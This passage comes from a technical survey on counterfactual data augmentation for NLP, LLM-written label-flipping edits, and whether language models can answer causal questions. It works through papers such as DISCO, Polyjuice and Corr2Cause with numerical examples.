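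In this example, the gap closes if the training data also contain neutral reviews. Only a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product writes those, so the editor guesses correctly and produces a positive copy. Mouli and colleagues prove that, in general, the problem can remain even when the editor edits every possible text. For example, let an attribute Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let a hidden number U be 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and let the "text" be their sum, X = Z + U.

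| Text X | Possible explanations | More likely value of Z | Edited copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Z = 0, U = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Z = 1, U = 0 or Z = 0, U = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Z = 0, U = 2 or Z = 1, U = 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Z = 1, U = 2 | 1 | 2 |

The copies link 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 2. A model can therefore treat every original and its copy alike by giving one answer for 0 and 1 and another for 2 and 3. But when U is 1, a fifth of the time, changing Z moves the text between 1 and 2 and changes the model's answer. The model is therefore not counterfactually invariant by Veitch and colleagues' definition, even though each guess was the best one available.

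Mouli and colleagues suggest giving editors several likely contexts for each text, or sampling the contexts in proportion to their probability. They give a proof but no experiments, so it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice. The problem doesn't arise in the same form in Feder and colleagues' notes, because the hospital records who wrote each one. In the numerical example, too, an editor who knew Z would sometimes change a 1 to a 2, which supplies the missing link.

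### Augmentation as an intervention

The methods so far aim at better predictions. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, ask whether augmentation can also improve estimates of what happens to Y when someone changes X. They assume that

Y = f(X) + ξ

where ξ contains everything else that affects Y, including hidden confounders. Ordinary regression then gives a biased estimate of f.

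Some changes to X are known to leave f(X) the same. For example, a rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat. If we apply such changes at random and keep each Y, the new data have the same distribution as if someone had intervened on the process that produces X. This intervention is called soft because it changes that process without fixing X at a chosen value. It can weaken the association between X and the hidden confounders.

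Take two features that share a hidden cause c with the outcome:

x₁ = c + u₁
x₂ = c + u₂
y = x₁ + c + u_y

All the terms on the right except x₁ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true effects are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Since x₂ has no effect, we can add random noise to it without changing y. The table shows the regression weights with and without noise of variance 3. The last column is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true effect f(X) when X is set by intervention to values drawn from its distribution in the original data.

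| | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No augmentation | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Noise added to x₂ | 1.44 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Noise added to x₁ | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Adding noise to x₂ reduces the total error by bringing the weight on x₂ closer to the truth. It also makes the estimated effect of x₁ slightly worse, because the regression relies less on x₂ and more on x₁ as a sign of c. As the noise grows without limit, the weight on x₁ approaches 1.5 and the error approaches 0.5, so the method reduces confounding bias but doesn't remove it.

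Akbar and colleagues prove for linear models with normally distributed variables that an augmentation of this kind never increases the error when there are unlimited data. They write the condition for no improvement as

E[GX | G] ⊥ E[X | ξ]

where G is the random choice of change and GX is the changed input. In words, augmentation helps if it alters features that are associated with the hidden causes. (If ⊥ means ordinary right angles, the condition misses some cases. Noise in x₂ also helps when x₂ is associated with x₁ but not with c, because ordinary regression then gives x₂ a misleading weight as well.)

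Akbar and colleagues also propose a stronger version based on instrumental variables. An instrument changes X, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects Y only through X, so economists can use it to estimate the effect of X. The random choice G has these three properties, but it has no influence on Y, so it can't determine f by itself. They therefore add the ordinary regression error, weighted by α, to the instrumental-variable error. In the linear case, this is equivalent to multiplying the variance of the augmentation by 1 + 1/α. With α = 0.5, noise of variance 1 has the effect of noise of variance 3.

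In simulations with 32 features and 2,048 examples, augmentation estimated the true effects more accurately than ordinary regression as confounding increased, and the stronger version was more accurate still. The methods ranked the same way on measurements from an optical device, where a hidden variable controlled two lights. One light affected the camera that recorded the images, and the other the sensor whose voltage the model had to predict. On the coloured digits from Arjovsky and colleagues' work, small random changes in hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position substantially improved accuracy when the colour association reversed, and a stronger version did best overall. The augmented data sets were the same size as the originals, so the gains did not come from having more examples.

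In these tests, the researchers could check the result against a known answer or a changed environment. Someone with only observational data has neither. Choosing α also poses the same difficulty as choosing λ for invariant risk minimisation, although cross-validation gave sensible values of α in the simulations.

The guarantee also depends on the augmentation leaving the outcome unchanged. Adding noise to x₁ while keeping y weakens the link between the real cause and the outcome, so the regression relies more on the spurious feature and the error rises from 0.67 to 0.96, as the last row of the table shows. Akbar and colleagues suggest using every available augmentation that preserves the outcome, in the hope that some will affect spurious features, but the observational data cannot confirm which ones preserve it.

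## Label-flipping examples written by models, 2021 to 2026

Workers who edited examples by hand spent minutes on each one and tended to repeat the same few changes. A language model can write many different edits in that time, so from 2021 researchers increasingly used models to produce label-flipping edits. The labels on these edits were less reliable, because a model asked to make a sentence false may well return one that is still true, a mistake workers usually avoid.

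### One sentence pair from start to finish

In most of these systems, researchers choose seed examples and a language model writes several edits of each. A person or another model then checks whether each edit fits its intended label, and researchers add those that pass to the training set alongside the originals.

*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) automated the whole process for natural language inference. Its seeds were ambiguous SNLI pairs, those on which a model's predictions had varied most during training. In one pair from Kaushik and colleagues' data, the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". To change this label to contradiction, the system would divide the premise into phrases, blank out one at a time, and prompt OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the hypothesis becomes false. It tries every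 phrase because nobody knows in advance which ones can flip the label.

Simple rules then remove edits that copy the prompt or repeat the original sentences, and also those that rely on common negation words or heavy word overlap, two shortcuts that human editors had strengthened. A classifier that is already good at the task, called the teacher, scores the remaining edits. If P is the old premise, P′ the new one, H the hypothesis and l′ the intended label, the score is

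Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H)

Suppose that the teacher gives the original pair a 2% probability of contradiction, and that GPT-3 returns the following edits. (The edits and probabilities are invented.)

| Edited premise | Probability of contradiction | Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is cutting something with her teeth. | 0.92 | 0.90 | Kept |
| A woman is cutting paper with scissors. | 0.02 | 0.00 | Dropped because the label has not changed |
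| A woman is not cutting anything. | – | – | Dropped earlier because of "not" |
| A man is cutting something with scissors. | 0.62 | 0.60 | Depends on the threshold |

The edit about the man is doubtful because a woman outside the description might also be using a tool. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model than GPT-3, on ambiguous originals and the edits that passed.

### Measuring the edits

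The flip rate is the share of edits to which human judges give the intended label. The soft flip rate counts any label other than the original. Chen and colleagues had three workers label each of 510 edits by GPT-3. The flip rate was 83.1%, compared with 82.6% for the human edits of SNLI, a difference that could easily be chance. The soft flip rate was 93.3% for GPT-3 and 88.2% for people. GPT-3 did better than people at turning contradictions into entailments (92.4% against 82.3%) but worse at turning entailments into contradictions (78.5% against 86.4%), which people can do by simply adding a negation.

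Researchers usually measure closeness by edit distance, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the text. Changing "with scissors" to "with her teeth" in an eight-word sentence takes two edits, so the distance is 0.25. To measure fluency, they ask people whether a native speaker could have written the text, or calculate its perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability.

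A common measure of diversity is self-BLEU, which is high when texts share many word sequences. Chen and colleagues report 0.23 for their edits and 0.79 for the human ones. But some researchers calculate it by comparing each edit with its own original. A low score then means only that the edit is far from the original, and the measure adds little to edit distance.

No single measure identifies good training data. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found that text a language model generated without having to resemble the original had the lowest perplexity of all the versions they compared, but was less useful for training than text that kept the original's main concepts.

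### Different ways to write an edit

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose what kind of change to make to a sentence and where to make it. It uses GPT-2, trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, each marked with one of eight control codes such as "negation", "insert" or "quantifier". Given "A dog is embraced by the woman", the quantifier code can change "a dog" to "three dogs", and the code for changing a single word can replace "embraced" with "attacked".

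A fixed list of codes limits the variety of edits. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, therefore first search a large collection of text for sentences that might suggest a change. Their search program represents texts as vectors. It learns from originals q, their human-edited versions p⁺ and their paraphrases p⁻ by minimising

−log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

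where sim is the similarity of two vectors. The loss is low when an original is close to its edited version and far from its paraphrases, so the program learns to look for text on a similar subject with a different label. GPT-3 then edits the original using words from the sentences found.

In one example, the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135". GPT-3 on its own contradicted the premise by inserting "not". The search found a sentence about someone's sister who spent over $2,000 on a computer she would probably never use. Using words from that sentence, GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are probably over $135", which adds variety but is less certain to contradict the premise. Across the MNLI edits, searching first reduced the share that relied on negation from about 15% to 7%.

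Howard and colleagues allow much larger changes. They extract the main concepts from a sentence in a film review, such as "plot devices", and use a version of GPT-2 trained only on reviews of the opposite sentiment. The program looks for the text y that maximises

p(y | x) − λ · Σ_j (1 − C_j)

where x is the beginning of the original, C_j is 1 if concept j appears in y and 0 if it does not, and λ is a large penalty. One reviewer had to rent a Dreamcast to play a game and could not wait to buy it for PS2. The edited version still mentions both consoles, but its author "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

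*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) edits a summary of the text instead of its words. A language model reduces the text to triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). Several classifiers then vote on which words matter. Words important to a majority count as deciding the label, and those important to only a few as possibly spurious. The language model changes the triples that contain deciding words, keeps those that contain possibly spurious words, and writes a new text from the result. The system also shuffles and sometimes drops the other triples to add variety.

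The most recent of these systems changes the choice of seeds. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looks for pairs of neighbouring words that predict a label suspiciously well. The score for word pair w and label l is

log(count(w, l)) · log( P(l | w) / P(l) )

In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses, all of them contradictions, so its score is about 8. "In the" occurs in roughly 13,900 contradictions, but these are only 42% of the hypotheses that contain it, so its score is about 2. If the formula used the count instead of its logarithm, "in the" would come first. The system takes examples that contain the highest-scoring word pairs and uses a language model, gpt-5-mini, to change the premise so that the same hypothesis gets a different label. "Nobody is" then appears equally often with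 contradiction and entailment.

### Checking whether the label flipped

As *AutoCAD* (2022) points out, Polyjuice does not target a particular label, so people still have to label its output. Wu and colleagues found that 40% to 63% of its edits, depending on the task, kept the original label. Labelling is still quicker than writing. Wu and colleagues estimate that a usable NLI edit takes 36 seconds of work, compared with about two minutes for one written by hand. Bowman and colleagues' annotators needed 60 to 80 seconds to write a new hypothesis, so the cost ratio r of an edit to a new hypothesis would be about 0.45 to 0.6, within the range where Khashabi and colleagues found edits worthwhile. This comparison is rough because the workers and tasks differed.

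Other researchers skipped the check. Dixit and colleagues trained on every edit under its intended label. When they later examined samples by hand, about 40% of the labels were wrong for both film reviews and MNLI. Howard and colleagues checked 50 edits from the version of their system that stays closer to the original, and only about half had changed the sentiment. In both cases, the edits still improved accuracy on several other data sets.

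Counting words shows how this is possible. Suppose "boring" appears in 100 negative reviews and no positive ones, and "horror" appears in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. A language model edits a copy of every review without changing the word "horror". It fails to change the sentiment in 40% of the copies, but every copy still gets the opposite label.

| | "Boring", negative | "Boring", positive | "Horror", negative | "Horror", positive |
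|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Originals and copies | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

"Horror" no longer predicts the label, because each copy has the opposite label from its original whether or not the edit worked. The 40 failed copies still contain "boring" but are labeled positive, so reviews with that word are now negative 71% of the time instead of always. Wrong labels therefore make the real feature less predictive but don't make the spurious one predictive again, at least if the failed edits leave "boring" in place and the word isn't added to other reviews. If every edit failed, "boring" would also stop predicting the label.

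An automatic filter can produce much cleaner labels. Chen and colleagues report a flip rate of 83% after filtering, while roughly 60% of the labels in Dixit and colleagues' unfiltered data were correct, although the seeds, prompts and judges also differed. It is less clear whether cleaner labels also produce a better classifier. Chen and colleagues write that the cost of prompting kept them from testing every part of their system separately, so their results do not show how much of the benefit comes from the filter.

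Román Jaimes uses two language models as judges and keeps an edit only if both approve it. One judge is the same model that wrote the edits, so it may approve its own mistakes. Román Jaimes also instructs the judges to treat a premise as a complete description of the scene, which makes "A man is cutting something with scissors" contradict "A woman uses a tool". This fits how workers wrote SNLI, but a model that learns this rule may find contradictions in ordinary text where there are none.

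### Accuracy on other data

The table gives accuracy on data that the models had not trained on, first with ordinary training data and then with machine-written edits.

| Source | Task | Model trained | Accuracy on other data | Equal-size baseline of ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sentiment | RoBERTa-base | Twitter 88.9% → 90.7%; Yelp 90.0% → 90.1% | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | NLI | RoBERTa-base | MNLI 86.1% → 86.0% | Yes |
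| Howard and colleagues | Sentiment | RoBERTa-base | Amazon 90.4% → 91.9%; Yelp 94.7% → 94.8% | Yes |
| Dixit and colleagues | Sentiment | DeBERTa-base | Twitter 75.3% → 78.1%; Yelp 90.0% → 92.0% | Yes, but not the figures shown |
| Dixit and colleagues | NLI | DeBERTa-base | SNLI 83.8% → 84.3% | No |
| Chen and colleagues | NLI | RoBERTa-large | Hard MNLI pairs 78.0% → 79.2% | No, the ordinary set was larger |
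| Jin and colleagues | Sentiment | BERT-base | Human-edited film reviews 52.3% → 87.2% | No |
| Román Jaimes | NLI | ELECTRA-Small | None from another source | No |

In comparisons at equal size, the gains were small. Polyjuice helped on Twitter data and on human-edited film reviews (86.5% to 89.7%), but made little difference on ordinary reviews. For NLI, it did not improve results on MNLI but added up to about 3 points on special test sets. In a pilot study, randomly chosen NLI edits may have been no better than the same amount of ordinary data, which would match Huang and colleagues' results. Wu and colleagues therefore had Polyjuice change features that seemed likely to matter, such as prepositions. They also found that too high a share of edits could reduce the benefit.

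Howard and colleagues kept the training set at 8,173 sentences and replaced 2,203 of them with edits. The version of their system that stayed closer to the original sentences raised accuracy by 1.5 points on Amazon reviews and 0.8 on Twitter, though the Twitter gain was smaller than the usual variation between runs. A 1.7-point gain on short film reviews from another collection, SST-2, is harder to interpret because they had trained the text generator on SST-2, including its test set.

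In Dixit and colleagues' baseline, adding 1,700 Amazon film reviews to the full set of IMDb reviews, an increase of 7%, lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 84.6% to 73.2%. It is hard to see why so few ordinary reviews would lower accuracy so much, so it is more cautious to compare the edits with no added data. By that comparison, the edits raised SST-2 accuracy by 6.2 points. For NLI, Dixit and colleagues compared their edits with an equal number of examples from WANLI, whose sentence pairs GPT-3 wrote and people labelled. The edits were better on some tests and worse on others.

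Chen and colleagues' results are the strongest for NLI. A model trained on 75,000 ambiguous originals and edits did better on all ten of their tests than one trained on 100,000 randomly chosen SNLI pairs, and better on eight of the ten than one trained on all 549,367. The amount of data therefore can't explain the advantage, but the choice of ambiguous seeds and the knowledge of GPT-3 and the teacher may have helped. Training on the edits also gave better results on seven tests than training on 102,885 examples from WANLI. Training on WANLI gave better results on the other three, including HANS (89.4% to 70.7%), which tests whether models assume a hypothesis is true because it reuses the premise's words. Since WANLI was built from another data set, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing either.

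The large gain for CoBA in the table probably reflects a weak baseline. Without augmentation, BERT scored only 52.3% on human-edited reviews, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' BERT reached 82.2% after training on 1,707 original reviews. Jin and colleagues also report that CoBA raised the AUC of models trained on IMDb from 63.2 to 83.2 on SST-2 and from 61.2 to 74.0 on Yelp. These figures may not measure sentiment classification. The paper compares them with results from a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and 63.2 would be surprisingly low for a sentiment classifier trained on one set of film reviews and tested on another. AugGPT, which adds varied text from a language model without targeting spurious features, did nearly as well as CoBA, at 83.0 and 71.6.

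Román Jaimes measures how often a model labels both an original and its edited version correctly. Further training on selected originals and their edits raised this from 63.5% to 81.0%, but the 468 test edits came from the same pipeline as the training edits and target many of the same word pairs. The experiment is more informative about how to combine edited and ordinary data. Training on only these examples lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 89.4% to 84.1%. Adding an equal number of freshly drawn ordinary pairs to each pass through the data limited the drop to 88.4%, with the same gain on the edits.

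### Human and machine edits compared

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with edits by Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, a smaller open model. They trained RoBERTa to recognise sexism and hate speech, kept all training sets the same size, and tested the resulting classifiers on several data sets from other sources. Edits made up half of each augmented set for hate speech but a quarter for sexism, because the human editors had only turned sexist posts into non-sexist ones.

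For hate speech, human edits worked best, and ChatGPT's worked almost as well. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Models trained on edits from Polyjuice or Flan-T5 did poorly on data from other sources. The edits of "I do not like female engineering teachers" show one reason. Polyjuice replaced "engineering" with "managers", which made the sentence ungrammatical but left it sexist. ChatGPT wrote that the speaker has no preference for female or male teachers, which changes the label.

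To look for such failures across the whole data set, Sen and colleagues measured how much each text helps a model predict its recorded label:

log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | no text)

If both labels are equally common, a text that raises the probability of the recorded label from 50% to 90% scores 0.85. A text that lowers it to 10% scores −2.3, which often means that the recorded label is wrong. Edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice tended to score low, and Sen and colleagues conclude that many changed the text too little to flip the label.

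The comparison somewhat favored the human edits, because earlier researchers had checked them and removed invalid ones. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked to see how well a fully automatic process would work. Part of the human edits' advantage may therefore come from the checking rather than from having people write them. Current language models probably also follow an instruction to flip a label more reliably than ChatGPT did in 2023.

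In sentiment classification, the ranking of human and model edits was less consistent. Models trained on Dixit and colleagues' generated edits scored 0.7 to 2.6 points higher on Twitter, Yelp and SST-2 than models trained on the same number of human edits, even though many of the generated edits had wrong labels. In Howard and colleagues' equal-size comparison, human edits gave scores 1.6 points higher on Twitter and about equal on Amazon and Yelp. In both studies, human edits gave better results on test reviews that people had edited, where models trained on human edits can benefit from having learned the editors' habits.

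People and machines can also share the work. Dixit and colleagues asked workers to edit 200 MNLI examples, and showed some of them sentences that the team's search program had found. The workers who saw these sentences wrote edits that were more varied and differed more from the originals.

### New shortcuts in the edits

An edit that flips the label can still mislead a model if it also changes a spurious feature. Jin and colleagues give an example whose premise describes a woman talking on a phone by the ocean. A human editor wrote a contradictory hypothesis that begins with "He". CoBA changed the woman to a man in both sentences and put him in a new car. CoBA swaps gender words to reduce gender bias, but the resulting pair no longer isolates what makes the hypothesis false.

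CoBA's vote could also select the wrong words to change. The classifiers all learn from the same data, so they may share a shortcut. If most of them rely on "horror", the vote will select it as a word that decides the label, and the language model may remove it from negative reviews to make them positive. That would strengthen the association between horror and negative reviews.

Patterns in a language model's writing can also become shortcuts. When Dixit and colleagues used GPT-3 without the search step, its edits lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%. Using an ordinary keyword search lowered it further, to 60.5%, while their trained search program raised it to 72.6%. In the first two cases, the edits apparently strengthened the word-overlap shortcut.

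Román Jaimes's method creates a similar risk. In one example, the language model inserted "tall" into a premise so that "A tall human standing" would follow from it. Many such edits would make shared words a better sign of entailment. Also, none of the edited pairs is labelled neutral, because the system turns entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other. A classifier that recognised the language model's style could therefore rule out neutral. This is plausible, since BERT could usually tell even human-edited reviews from the originals.

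Filters that judge one edit at a time cannot detect most of these patterns. Each premise with an added "tall" may be natural and correctly labelled, and the shortcut appears only in counts of how often shared words occur with entailment across the whole set. Chen and colleagues' rules against negation and heavy overlap help with two shortcuts that were already known. To find others, one could apply Román Jaimes's word-pair score to both the original data and the finished training set, and train a classifier to distinguish the edits from the originals.

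## Causal questions put to models trained on text, 2022 to 2026

People ask language models what would happen if a doctor doubled a dose or a shop raised its prices. Answering takes a different kind of knowledge from rewriting a review so that its label flips, which requires knowledge of how people praise and complain. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained to predict recorded text can answer such causal questions.

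### What observations leave open

The main theoretical reason for doubt is the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) present in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. For a structural causal model M, let L₁(M), L₂(M) and L₃(M) be its complete answers to questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. A higher level j collapses to a lower level i for the true model M\* if

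L_i(M) = L_i(M\*) implies L_j(M) = L_j(M\*) for every model M

In that case, knowing all the answers at the lower level would be enough to work out those at the higher one. By the theorem, the models for which this happens have measure zero, so the probability of drawing one at random is zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes one such model, which is finite and has no randomness. In it, the answers about interventions determine those about counterfactuals.

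Two fair coins that land the same way 90% of the time illustrate the theorem. In the records, both coins land heads 45% of the time, both land tails 45% of the time, and each mixed result occurs 5% of the time. At least three mechanisms would produce exactly these frequencies.

| Mechanism | Coins agree | P(Y = heads \| do(X = heads)) |
|---|---|---|
| X lands fairly and Y copies it 90% of the time | 90% | 0.9 |
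| Y lands fairly and X copies it 90% of the time | 90% | 0.5 |
| Both copy a hidden fair coin, each about 94.7% of the time | 90% | 0.5 |

A system that predicted the records perfectly would still have no basis for choosing between 0.9 and 0.5, and a larger network would not help. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that causal models built from neural networks can reproduce a structural causal model's answers at all three levels, but also that the hierarchy theorem applies to them. The networks are flexible enough to represent the right answers, but the data don't determine which answers those are. Finding them requires added assumptions, such as the causal graph in the hospital example, or an experiment.

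### Causal facts written down in text

Text can include descriptions of experiments as well as the results of coin tosses. Someone may have written, "We taped the first coin heads up, and the second still landed heads only half the time." A language model is trained to predict this sentence like any other, but the sentence answers a question that the records of tosses did not settle, which is whether the first coin affects the second.

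In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call this a possible loophole in the theorem. A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by analysing measurements from many cities or by reading it in an encyclopedia. They define a meta-model as a causal model whose observational data can answer interventional questions about another model. An encyclopedia is roughly the output of such a meta-model, because its writers have already worked out what causes what and written it down.

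Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer occurred in its training text and giving that answer minimises its training error. The model would then be repeating causal knowledge like a parrot. They acknowledge that they have not proved this, and they consider a proof close to infeasible because it would have to trace the causal facts in the training data and show that they were the best answers by the training objective. Their experiments test only whether models answer correctly, so the results alone cannot distinguish repetition from reasoning.

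In the best-known favorable results, Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did better than earlier methods on causal benchmarks. According to the survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 correctly identified which of two variables causes the other 97% of the time and answered counterfactual questions correctly 92% of the time.

Zečević and colleagues reply that high accuracy on the standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs does not show that a language model can infer causes. The collection has 108 pairs, such as altitude and temperature. The models are given the names of the variables but not the measurements, so they can answer from their training text. The collection's creators also don't guarantee that every recorded answer is correct.

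This reply concerns how GPT-4 gets its answers, and does not make them less useful. The analyst working with the hospital records needed to know that severity affects treatment, and a model trained on a great deal of medical text could supply that kind of knowledge. It would help much less with a new drug that nobody has written about.

Zečević and colleagues also asked questions that require combining given facts, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% of 20 such questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them, while always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 may have seen these questions, because an earlier version of the paper was online before it was trained. GPT-4 also answered 13 of 15 further questions correctly, including all six about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. The researchers do not raise the same concern about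 these 15. GPT-4 can't have read about what causes the invented things, though it may well have read many arguments of the same form.

### Learning how to experiment

A model might also learn from text how to discover causes. Suppose the training data contain thousands of reports in which someone receives a new pair of coins, forces one to show heads, watches the other, and draws a conclusion. A model that learned to imitate them could do the same with a pair it had never seen. This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the model gets the missing information from its own experiment.

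In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues conclude that systems can learn strategies for experimenting from purely passive training, particularly when the training data include explanations. They still expect systems trained through their own actions to develop more robust strategies, and they do not claim that passive learning removes the problem of confounding. These strategies help only a system that can act, because a language model that has to answer from a fixed table of records gets no new information from knowing how it would experiment.

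### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The two coins show how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y shows heads, sees neither coin, and wins one point if it is right. Before each bet it learns how someone will interfere: with probability q they set Y to tails, and otherwise they set X to heads. Then

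P(Y = heads) = (1 − q) · P(Y = heads | do(X = heads))

Betting on heads is best as long as 1 − q times the interventional probability exceeds 0.5. If X drives Y, that probability is 0.9, so a perfect agent switches to tails at q = 0.44, where 0.56 × 0.9 is about 0.5. If Y drives X, the agent bets on tails for every q above zero. An observer who sees only the bets can recover the interventional probability by dividing 0.5 by 1 − q at the switching point. Richens and Everitt show that, with enough switching points, an observer can recover the whole causal graph and all its probabilities for the variables that affect the payoff.

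Real agents make mistakes, and the regret δ is how much an agent loses on average compared with the best decision. With a regret of up to 0.02 points, the agent might switch anywhere between q = 0.43 and q = 0.46, and the observer would estimate the true value of 0.9 as between 0.88 and 0.92. In general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

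The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions, which fix, shift or otherwise change a variable without regard to the others, including variables the agent cannot see. The variables must include all common causes, each must have finitely many values, and the best decision must depend on how they are distributed. Even then, the result holds for almost all environments, but not for some finely tuned ones. The agent's decision also must not influence the environment that determines its payoff. The theorem therefore covers deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which does not affect the rain, but not a decision that would change the weather. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this last restriction.

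"Learned" here means that one could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. The network need not contain anything that looks like a graph. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals. Agents with narrower abilities may need less causal knowledge. The same paper finds that an agent concerned only with its immediate reward need not learn how its actions change the environment.

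The theorem does not show that any existing language model is robust enough to satisfy these conditions. It is also consistent with the hierarchy theorem. At q = 0.3, the best bet is heads if X drives Y (63% heads) and tails if Y drives X (35% heads), so an agent that has seen only the coins' records cannot be sure of choosing the better bet. Richens and Everitt make the same point more generally, writing that training across many environments rewards learning a causal model, but that an agent cannot learn one that the training data leave undetermined.

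### Corr2Cause

Replacing familiar variables with letters can test reasoning separately from recall. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this in Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 items. Each item lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables and proposes a causal relation between two of them. The model must determine whether the relation follows.

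One item describes a closed system of three variables in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The hypothesis that A directly affects C is valid. If C caused A or B, or passed an influence from one to the other, A and B would be correlated, so both must directly affect C. In a simpler item, the only information is that A correlates with B. The hypothesis that A directly affects B is invalid, because B could affect A instead. To label the items, a program lists every causal graph compatible with the stated correlations and marks a hypothesis as valid only if it holds in all of them.

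The answer to the three-variable item depends on the phrase "closed system", which means that there are no hidden variables. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn the item into a story about junk food, television and obesity, GPT-4 left out this condition. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a hidden factor such as income could influence both junk food and obesity.

Only about 15% of the test items are valid, so a model that always says "invalid" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score for the valid items, which combines precision and recall:

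F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering "valid" gives a precision of 15.2% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 26.4. GPT-4 scored only slightly higher in 2023, at 29.1. The best of the 17 models, a version of BART trained for natural language inference, scored 33.4.

Training on the task raised scores greatly, but two changes to the test items removed much of the gain. One change reworded the hypotheses, for instance from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and the other renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z. Both are attribute-flipping edits used as tests, since neither changes the right answer.

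| Model after training on Corr2Cause | Original items | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, already trained on MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 31.7 |

The likely reason is that, as in SNLI, the wording of a hypothesis helped predict its label. Phrases such as "a cause for" and even "for D but" occurred far more often in invalid hypotheses than in valid ones, so the models could do well without working out the graph. Using letters had removed real-world facts from the items but not all the shortcuts.

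### Reasoning models on Corr2Cause

The 2023 scores are a poor guide to later models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested two models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, without training them on the task. Their prompts described the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for this kind of problem. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given other variables. Next it finds patterns like the one in the three-variable item, where two arrows must meet, and determines which other arrows follow. The model then checks the hypothesis against the resulting graph.

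| | All steps in one prompt | Four prompts, one per step |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |

These F1 scores are far above GPT-4's 29.1, but GPT-4 received only the question, with no procedure to follow. Even so, some of the difference must come from the models themselves. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, had already led five language models through the algorithm one step at a time. This worked better than other prompts, but Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar note that most of those models still scored below 50.

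With four prompts, o3-mini's F1 was 1.00 for finding the links, 0.99 for the meeting arrows, 0.95 for the remaining arrows and 0.84 for the final judgement. These models can therefore carry out a causal procedure quite reliably when someone gives it to them, but the experiment does not show whether they would choose the right procedure unprompted.

The letters prevent the models from relying on facts about the world, but the test items had been public since 2023, so the models could have been trained on them. Changing the letters and rewording the items would help check for this. Sgouritsa and colleagues found that their gains persisted after both changes, which suggests that following explicit steps makes a model less dependent on surface wording than fine-tuning does. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used a single benchmark and left robustness on other data to future work.

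### Newer tests

Results from 2026 are harder to interpret. CounterBench is a set of formal counterfactual questions, and *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes that language models had scored close to chance on it. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports the following accuracies on 1,200 CounterBench questions, each with a margin of error of two to three points.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
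| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 50.3% |
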